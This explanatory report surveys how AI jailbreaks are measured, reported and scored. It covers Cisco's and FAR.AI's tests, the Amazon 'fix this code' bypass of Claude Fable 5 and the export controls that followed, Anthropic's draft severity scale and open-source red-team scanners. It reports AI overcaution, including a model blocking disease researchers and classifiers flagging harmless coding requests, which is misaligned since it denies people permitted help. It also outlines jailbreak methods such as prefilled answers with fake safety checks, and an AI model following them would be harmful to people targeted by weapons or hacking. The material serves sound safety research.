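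In Cisco's tests, 88.3% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but only 43.5% did when Cisco switched on the model's reasoning mode (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A report that names the model but not its settings may therefore describe a configuration its readers aren't using.

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed 34.1% of the single-message attacks but only 7.9% of the multi-turn ones, the best result of any model. This is odd, because an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after the first. Extra messages could hardly have lowered the rate if both tests had used the same requests, attacks and counting method, so the two tests probably contained different attacks. Cisco is right that a single-message score can't replace a multi-turn one, but for the same reason the gap doesn't show that Nova becomes safer as a conversation continues.

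SiliconANGLE also reports that the 6,986 multi-turn attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five attacks per conversation. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 97. Every figure in the multi-turn ranking could depend on whether Cisco counted conversations or the attacks within them.

In July 2026 Cisco's researchers tested chatbots with questions about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation by gradually steering around the restrictions. *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (Vivek, 2026) also stresses the researchers' persistence. The finding is worrying even without a success rate, because an attack that works in five turns takes little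 effort.

Constantin's headline includes the claim that success rates "hit 88%". This is almost certainly the 88.3% from Cisco's May report, which covered many kinds of attacks on Grok. Grok was not one of the three chatbots in the July story. A reader would naturally take the figure as the chance of getting a leading chatbot to help with a biological weapon.

What counts as success also matters more here than in most tests, because "information about biological weapons" could be anything from the history of a disease to usable laboratory instructions. The same article mentions that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The success rate doesn't measure this problem, so a model that refused every question about disease would score a perfect 0% even though it would be useless to a doctor.

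### FAR.AI's stress tests

FAR.AI has nothing to sell to companies that use AI, and it has tested several models after their release. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model blocked every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks or other terrorism. The researchers then tried three kinds of jailbreak through DeepSeek's official service:

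| Attack | How it works | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Pretends that the model is in an unrestricted test mode | The user's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Authority manipulation | Invents a user with special permission | The user's message and the system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Response prefill | Writes the start of the model's answer, including a fake safety check that approves the request | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

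Prefilling is a normal feature of some services. A programmer who wants a list might start the answer with "1." and let the model continue. The attack exploits the model's tendency to continue in the same direction as the preceding text.

Somebody had posted the public jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. This is the most useful finding in the report, because DeepSeek could have tried the same prompt before the release. The researchers looked at ability as well as willingness to answer, and report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

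The report doesn't state the number of requests or identify the judge. If each request counts once, a rate of 99.6% requires at least 223 requests, so the sample was probably more than four times the size of the 50 Cisco used for R1. Omitting the judge is more serious. False alarms can't have added much to a rate this close to 100% if most attacks really succeeded, but a lenient judge could also have produced that rate by counting vague answers as successes.

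Ubicloud, a cloud provider, got much better results from the same model. In its test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. Ubicloud used JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with two attack methods that researchers had published years earlier, one of them the gibberish strings of Zou and colleagues. A model can resist well-known attacks that developers have had years to prepare for and still fail against a jailbreak posted on social media. The model did worse on plain harmful requests in Ubicloud's test than in FAR.AI's, scoring 84.42 where FAR.AI found that it blocked them all, so the two probably used different requests or standards.

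Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and FAR.AI published its report 17 days later. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of direct requests. The rate rose to as much as 99.4% when they used prefilling to start its answer with a short piece of text. They used the same text each time, so the attack fits Anthropic's stricter sense of a universal jailbreak.

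*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about hacking from the model's training before releasing the weights. A jailbreak can make a model willing to help but can't give it knowledge it never learned, so its answers to hacking requests may be less useful than the jailbreak success rate suggests. This offers little reassurance about chemical and biological requests, which Moonshot's cut didn't target.

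#### Do jailbreaks of open models matter?

Kimi K3.1 Pro and the DeepSeek models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and change them. Several commenters on Cisco's R1 post argued that such a model has no "jail" to break out of. FAR.AI's research partly supports them. *Illusory Safety* (2025) covers attacks that remove a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. The attacks worked on R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a distilled version of R1, and on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune.

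A determined attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model instead of using a jailbreak. But fine-tuning takes some skill and a powerful computer, while the public jailbreak took 15 minutes and a DeepSeek account. Tests that find such easy jailbreaks help show what less capable attackers, who are more numerous, could do. DeepSeek could use a guardrail to block a known prompt on its own service, but as FAR.AI points out, it can't do anything about the copies people have already downloaded.

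#### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a measure that avoids some of the problems with success rates. FAR.AI ran the same program against four models with several hundred thousand prompts. The program breaks known jailbreaks into building blocks and combines them in new ways. FAR.AI counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks.

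Finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Other testers claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in its first week.

A price accounts for the number of tries because each one costs money, so nobody can make a model look worse by trying 392 times without the extra cost showing up in the result. But the price depends on FAR.AI's program, and the company says its figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the program did. The threshold of three quarters is also a choice, and a model that complies with 70% of requests would pass.

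FAR.AI writes as dramatically as the vendors do. It says that V4-Pro's safeguards "collapsed almost completely" and calls the leaderboard's findings alarming. It doesn't sell guardrails, but it also benefits from attention. In its article about its GPT-5 test, it announced that it had raised more than $30 million. Its leaderboard differs from the R1 reports in how carefully it states its limits. FAR.AI warns that a model without a known universal jailbreak isn't certified as secure, and it admits that it kept some attacks out of the test.

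### What a usable report must state

The elements of a good report are spread across several vendors' reports. Cisco named its prompt set, temperature setting and comparison models. Qualys gave the exact model version, the attack types and the number of attempts. FAR.AI tested direct requests as well as jailbreaks and reported how much time and access each attack needed. Enkrypt AI's report on R1 is the weakest because it doesn't give the number of prompts or identify the judge, and its most widely repeated figure is a ratio between two rates of unknown precision.

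Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they measure, to check that harmful requests really are harmful, and to publish the judge's accuracy for each model and each type of attack. An honest summary of a test needn't be long. This invented one has the necessary information:

> We sent 300 requests about weapons and hacking, listed in the appendix, to the full model through the developer's service, with default settings and no system prompt. We tried one fixed jailbreak five times on each request. The model gave harmful help at least once on 120 requests (40%) and in 330 of 1,500 attempts (22%). When we sent each request five times without the jailbreak, it gave harmful help at least once on 6 requests (2%). Two specialists scored 200 of the answers by hand. Our automatic judge caught 92% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. We tested and scored two other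 models the same way.

A reader can calculate the uncertainty from these numbers, correct for the judge's mistakes and decide whether 40% or 22% better fits their own situation. Another company could repeat the test, even if the publisher shares the jailbreak only with the developer and trusted researchers.

A company that wants to publish in the first week may not have time to score answers by hand. It can still show that a particular attack works, explain what the attacker needs and tell the developer, none of which requires a percentage or a ranking of models.

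## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the scoring of jailbreaks

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, to find flaws in software. The US government responded with export controls, and the model was off the market for almost three weeks. A year earlier, HiddenLayer had made far stronger claims about its Policy Puppetry jailbreak, but no developer seems to have replied in public.

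Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a cloud company that sells access to its models, not a specialist AI security vendor. But the case matters to anyone who publishes a jailbreak, because officials acted on Amazon's report before outsiders could check it. Anthropic and the government also had no common way to describe how serious the finding was, and Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale.

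### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations for dangerous requests and answers. If a classifier flagged a message about hacking or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

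Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who claimed a universal jailbreak in July, announced soon after the release that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what looked like the model's system prompt. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, that the others contained only public information, and that Pliny had gotten around the model's own refusals but not the classifiers.

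Screenshots can't settle this dispute. Anthropic may well be right that another model wrote some of the answers, since *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had replied. But Anthropic also counted a jailbreak only if it gave meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack, while most red-team reports count any harmful answer that the model should have refused.

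Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. a White House letter put both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

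US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export, even if that person lives in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The rules would also have barred Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the models.

On 15 June dozens of security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026) reported about 100 signatures in *‘Fix this code’*. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

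### "Fix this code"

Amazon hadn't published its report, so most public knowledge of it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked for an opinion. Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the experiment roughly like this:

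1. The researchers took open-source code with known CVEs and added new code with flaws that they had planted.
2. They told Fable 5 and two other Claude models, Mythos and Opus, to look through the code for security problems. Fable 5 declined.
3. They asked the models to "fix this code" instead, and Fable 5 did.
4. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

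Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says it did not bypass the model's guardrails. Anthropic's account sounds a little more serious. The company says the method got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The two accounts are compatible, because a test of a repair often has to carry out the attack. Suppose a program lets outsiders read private files if they ask for an oddly written file name. The obvious test asks for such a name and checks that the repaired program refuses. The same test reads the private file when run on an unrepaired copy.

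The researchers had found a real inconsistency, since Fable 5 refused to look for flaws but agreed to repair them, which requires finding them first. The finding was still modest. Rewording a request is the oldest kind of jailbreak. The model may have read about the known CVEs in its training data, and planted flaws are often easier to spot than ones that have survived years of use. Neither account suggests that Fable 5 found a previously unknown flaw or combined several flaws into a full attack, the ability that made Mythos notable.

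Moussouris goes slightly too far in saying that nothing was bypassed. In its later description of the classifiers, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities Fable 5 should not help with and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. By that standard, the safeguards should have stopped the single demonstration, however harmless it was in practice.

### Weaker models and a stricter classifier

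Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and did not report the number of attempts. If Haiku needed 50 tries and Fable 5 needed one, Haiku "could" still do it, but the comparison would be less reassuring. The open letter had made the same argument two weeks earlier and also named GPT-5.5 and Kimi, though Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. Their support is evidence of what these models can generally do, and it is consistent with Anthropic's result.

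Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic gives no rate for other ways of asking for the same thing. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

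The new classifier makes less difference to attackers than the percentage suggests. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration.

The classifier now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests it believed were probably harmless, as a safety margin. The signatories of the open letter wrote that security workers had joked about the protections on launch day.

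### Why the government acted

The government's reasoning reached the public mainly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they were not at Mythos's level. The official said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so that the national security agencies could prepare. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the government would not have imposed the controls if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports a further concern that foreign adversaries could do what American researchers had done.

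These arguments don't depend on the particular bugs in Amazon's report. Fable 5 is the Mythos model with filters, and Amazon's researchers got a reworded request past them within days. An official could reasonably worry that a patient attacker would reach the more dangerous abilities in a similar way.

Some evidence supported this worry. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic had disclosed this in its own documentation. In February the institute had introduced a general method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker starts with harmful prompts so distorted that some slip past the filter, and measures what share gets through. A program then adjusts an added text to raise that share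 while gradually removing the distortion, until the text works with undistorted prompts. The attacker needs only the system's replies, not access to its inner workings.

But a narrow bypass is weak evidence that a broad one would be easy to find. On 30 June Anthropic still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it evidently considered the institute's jailbreak narrower. FAR.AI's July tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak either.

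Export controls were also a strange remedy. Anthropic already kept foreign adversaries from using its models, according to Axios, so the controls newly excluded mainly allies and foreigners living in the United States. They also did not apply to rival models. In April, the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that model stayed on sale.

Politics may have influenced the decision. Kahn cites an Axios report that an administration source objected to Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer, calling her a "radical Democrat". Democratic senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the decision, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

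Amazon has said little. Its spokesperson told Axios that it is not uncommon for governments to "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon doesn't share the details. This suggests that the government approached Amazon, but Axios' sources say that Amazon called the government. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. As of mid-June it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic.

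Under coordinated disclosure, NVIDIA had 81 days to repair Triton and Microsoft had five months to repair EchoLeak. Anthropic had at most three days between releasing Fable 5 and losing it. Amazon's finding doesn't seem urgent enough to justify calling the authorities at once, though a company that believes it has found a threat to national security may have good reason to do so. It's also hard to see what Amazon gained commercially, since its cloud customers lost both models.

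### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software developers share a method for calculating CVSS scores, even if they dispute the results, but jailbreaks had no scoring method as widely accepted. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Developers and governments therefore need to decide which jailbreaks deserve an urgent response.

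After the relaunch Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. A scorer rates each one on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
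| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

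Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting models. A jailbreak that takes an expert weeks of prompting to reproduce but gives the attacker something no other tool offers would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain falls if the model produces many wrong answers, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the right ones.

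The sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, scorers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't block it soon, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

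#### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging component that many programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In December 2021, the capability gain would have been large, assuming no other tool could find Log4Shell. If the jailbreak worked only on this vulnerability, its breadth score would be 0, which would limit the total. The scorers could still raise the level, because Log4Shell was then a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

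Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new. Its capability gain is 0, which ends the scoring with a result of CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the alternatives available to attackers have changed. Under CVSS, by contrast, Log4Shell still has the maximum base score of 10, because that score reflects the damage a flaw can do, whatever other options attackers have.

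If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would also score at or near CJS-0, the bottom of the scale that Amazon is helping to write.

#### Problems with the draft

A jailbreak's score depends heavily on the tools the scorer compares it with, which for Anthropic include weaker AI models. If one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks that unlock the same abilities in other models can drop to CJS-0. This is a sensible way to measure what a single jailbreak adds, but attackers' abilities could keep growing with each new model even if every jailbreak got a low score.

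A jailbreak reported only to the developer scores 0 on the discoverability axis, while one posted online gets the maximum score. This is correct as a measure of danger, since more people can use a public technique. But a vendor that wants a high score for its press release would have a reason to publish first. If a developer based rewards on the CJS level, it would pay careful reporters less than careless ones. Developers could avoid this by scoring every report as if the technique were public when setting rewards.

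### Reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic

Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from outside researchers. Anthropic promises to review submissions and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it will begin deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

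Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not treat prompts that reveal them as a cybersecurity risk. Pliny's posting of the system prompt in June would therefore not have counted as a cyber jailbreak.

Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, developers dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared severity scale could shorten these disputes, but it wouldn't oblige developers to fix the jailbreaks.

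### Who should do the scoring?

Anthropic proposes to use CJS levels to decide how to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. The security specialist who writes Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility, just as a vulnerability scoring system run by software makers would.

Developers don't always play down their flaws. Microsoft, for example, scored EchoLeak higher than the National Vulnerability Database did. A developer knows its model and classifiers better than any outsider, and the rule against lowering a level removes one opportunity to bend the result. But the rule applies only after scorers have calculated a level. A developer can still set the capability gain to zero if it finds one other tool with the same ability, and Anthropic's experience in June shows how much money can depend on that judgement. Jailbreak scores need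 an outside check similar to the one for CVE records, where NIST compares the scores that companies assign with its own analysts' scores.

CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and rate its severity. Three of CNAS's four axes resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak lasts for one exchange, a whole conversation or an agent's long task. Anthropic's draft would benefit from this axis, because a full cyberattack takes many steps and a jailbreak that fails after one reply is much less useful. Government scorers wouldn't have a developer's commercial interest, but the critics of the June controls complained that the government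 had misjudged the risk.

OWASP, the software security organisation, began work on a scoring system before Anthropic did. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which was at version 0.8 in July, covers security flaws in AI systems generally, such as poisoned training data and manipulated models. It focuses first on the risks of AI agents. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score, and OWASP provides a calculator.

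Resilient Cyber thinks a jailbreak scale would fit most naturally within AIVSS. Its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, as well as Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, so developers would have a say but not sole control. The writer, who is also a founding member, admits to being biased. The two systems measure different things. CJS would help a developer decide how quickly to respond to a new technique, while AIVSS seems better suited to a company rating a flaw in an agent it has built.

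The same post warns against relying too heavily on any single score. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot can do much less harm than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, but CJS gives both the same level. CVSS base scores have a similar weakness, since they don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. CISA has stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that accounts for the circumstances.

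### The scale since July

In late November, Anthropic's page still described CJS as an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has made a similar proposal. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024. As of 10 September, the forum's *Publications* included no jailbreak scale. Two months later, Ferreira (2026) reported the proposal in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describing a CVSS-style rating system that grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes.

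The forum's involvement could help the scale spread, because its members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic hadn't named among its drafting partners. But the members build the models the scale would apply to, so Resilient Cyber's objection also holds for the forum's proposal.

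## Open-source scanners and attack toolkits released by vendors

Programs now do much of the searching for jailbreaks, and AI security vendors have released several of them as open source: promptfoo, Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, and Protect AI's LLM Guard and Vulnhuntr. All three companies were acquired between April 2025 and March 2026, and the tools have fared very differently since. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are comparable programs, but both companies earn most of their money outside AI security.

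| Tool | Purpose | Owner | Licence | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Attacks a model with prompts and reports how often it fails | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Version 0.18.0 available in December |
| PyRIT | Does the same, including in long conversations | Microsoft | MIT | Part of Microsoft's Foundry platform |
| promptfoo | Tests prompts, models and whole applications | OpenAI | MIT | New code until at least August |
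| Agent Scan, formerly MCP-Scan | Checks the tools that agents load | Snyk | Apache 2.0 | New code until at least August; needs a Snyk account |
| LLM Guard | Filters a model's inputs and outputs | Palo Alto Networks | MIT | Archived on 9 July |
| Vulnhuntr | Searches Python code for flaws | Palo Alto Networks | AGPL 3.0 | An outside developer maintains a fork |

All of these licences let anyone use and change the code. AGPL also requires people who offer a modified version, even as an online service, to publish their changes.

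### How an automated red-team tool works

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tried four tools and found the same basic design in all of them. Each tool pairs a set of attacks with a test that decides whether an attack succeeded. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a run of garak goes like this:

1. The user names the model or application to test.
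2. A probe sends it prompts that share one type of attack. garak has more than 190 probes, for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks and other failures. An optional component can first translate, paraphrase or encode the prompts.
3. The model answers each prompt five times by default.
4. A detector labels each answer as acceptable or as a failure.
5. garak reports how many answers passed. With the default setting, "840/840" means that the model gave acceptable answers to 168 prompts, five times each.

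garak mostly sends prompts that its developers stored in advance. Other tools have a language model write them. Giskard, for example, takes a description of a chatbot's job, writes rules that the chatbot should follow and then writes prompts that tempt it to break them. PyRIT can hold a whole conversation, in which an attacking model writes a message and a judge reads the reply and decides whether to continue.

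Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) wanted *garak* to let security staff who know little about machine learning test a model quickly. The tools achieve that, but their results are easy to misread. In NVIDIA's example output for attacks hidden in encoded text, an old GPT-3 model was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. ChatGPT was much more vulnerable, probably because it was better at decoding the text. A model can therefore pass a probe because it is too weak to follow the attacker's instructions.

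### One model, four success rates

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran about 5,000 prompts from garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models. These are the success rates that the tools reported for jailbreaks:

| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
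| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o's rate ranges from 8% to 55% across the tools. The ranking of models also changes, since Cohere's Command R did worst in three of the tests and second best in PyRIT's. The tools use different jailbreaks, so their rates needn't agree, but a vendor that wants an alarming figure could get one by choosing which free tool to use.

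The researchers also labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand to check the detectors. In the worst case, garak's detectors misjudged 37% of the answers. PyRIT, which uses language models as judges, had the smallest errors. But some of the published margins look like misprints, such as 0.01% for a test with 310 prompts, so PyRIT's lead may be smaller than it appears.

Many of the mistakes are simple. One rule treated any answer containing the word "unethical" as safe, so it passed a model that had said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule searched for a fictional character's name followed by a colon and missed an answer that left out the colon. Language models used as judges made other mistakes. One counted a reply as a refusal even though it also contained the forbidden advice. Giskard invented a rule that the chatbot must offer users a way to report problems, then failed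 it for politely declining to help with hacking.

### garak's detectors in 2026

In the most detailed recent test, *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran garak 0.13.2 on three models with 25 categories of attack and collected about 23,000 answers. They labeled the answers once with garak's own detectors, 82% of which follow fixed rules, and again with xAI's Grok 4.1. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

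A third judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, decided which was right in those 22 categories. It agreed with garak's detectors 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. garak's detectors correctly judged about 2% of the answers in a category called "Misleading" and about 21% in the malware category. Their fixed rules beat Grok in four categories, including one that tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, for which comparing strings is a sensible method.

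The 72% figure depends on the accuracy of GPT-5.2's verdicts. Erez checked 200 of them by hand and agreed with 93%, which is reassuring, but Erez was the only checker and knew the study. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 comparison, and both teams belong to Fujitsu, so an independent group should repeat the measurement.

Publishing rates from garak's default detectors saves very little money compared with using better judges. A scan cost about $15, and using Grok as the judge throughout added $5.25. Replacing only the few worst detectors added 15 cents and raised accuracy from 72% to 82%.

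*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper roughly estimates that detectors that match text patterns catch 90% of real successes and also flag 30% of harmless answers from modern models. At those rates, a model that gives in to 5% of attacks would appear to give in to about 33%, and one that never gives in would appear to give in to 30%. The scanner garak includes a dummy target that repeats every prompt back, which gives a quick way to check for this problem. Any success a detector reports there is a false alarm, because no model has complied.

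AppSec Santa notes that garak 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for success rates, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results. The intervals show how much a rate could vary by chance. Resampling alone can't reveal that a detector misreads a certain kind of answer, because the resampled results contain the same errors.

### promptfoo under OpenAI

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Developers use its program to compare models on their own test questions and to attack their applications before release. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Webster and D'Angelo, reports more than 350,000 users and customers in over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives 125,000 users and "30-plus" companies in its coverage of the same deal. The press figures may be older, but the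 gap is so large that neither set is strong evidence of how widely the tool is used.

Promptfoo's free edition includes up to 10,000 attack prompts a month, according to Sacra's *Free Tier as Distribution Engine*. Companies pay for shared dashboards, staff logins, compliance reports and more prompts. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that Promptfoo has little choice but to offer a free edition, because garak already provides the basic tests for free.

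OpenAI bought Promptfoo to build its tests into Frontier, a platform for running AI agents in businesses. Promptfoo promised that its tool would remain open source, and so far it has. The project had 8,187 recorded changes in April 2026, and a copy from August has 8,699.

OpenAI, Promptfoo's new owner, has a conflict of interest because the tool ranks OpenAI's models against those of its competitors. Promptfoo lists one of them, Anthropic, among its users. There is no sign that OpenAI has tilted the tests, and outsiders could find a biased judge or a missing attack because the code is public. But OpenAI now sets the defaults, which most users will run.

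### MCP-Scan becomes Agent Scan

MCP-Scan looks for hidden instructions in the tools that an agent loads. Snyk acquired it along with Invariant Labs, a 2024 spin-off from ETH Zurich, and renamed it Agent Scan. It now also checks "skills", sets of instructions that users add to an agent.

According to Snyk's project page, the program searches the computer for the settings files of agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, connects to every MCP server listed there and collects the descriptions of its tools. It runs some checks locally and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for the rest. Snyk's service combines language models with fixed rules, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*.

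To read a local server's tool descriptions, Agent Scan has to start the server, which means running whatever command the settings contain. OX Security warned about such commands in April 2026. Agent Scan shows the command and asks before running it, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers on an isolated machine.

Snyk's Agent Scan requires a Snyk account to run a scan. Without one, the program only lists the tools and their descriptions, according to Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan*, a hands-on review from May 2026. The review also says that Agent Scan immediately finds real vulnerabilities, but the reviewer had no account and couldn't run a scan.

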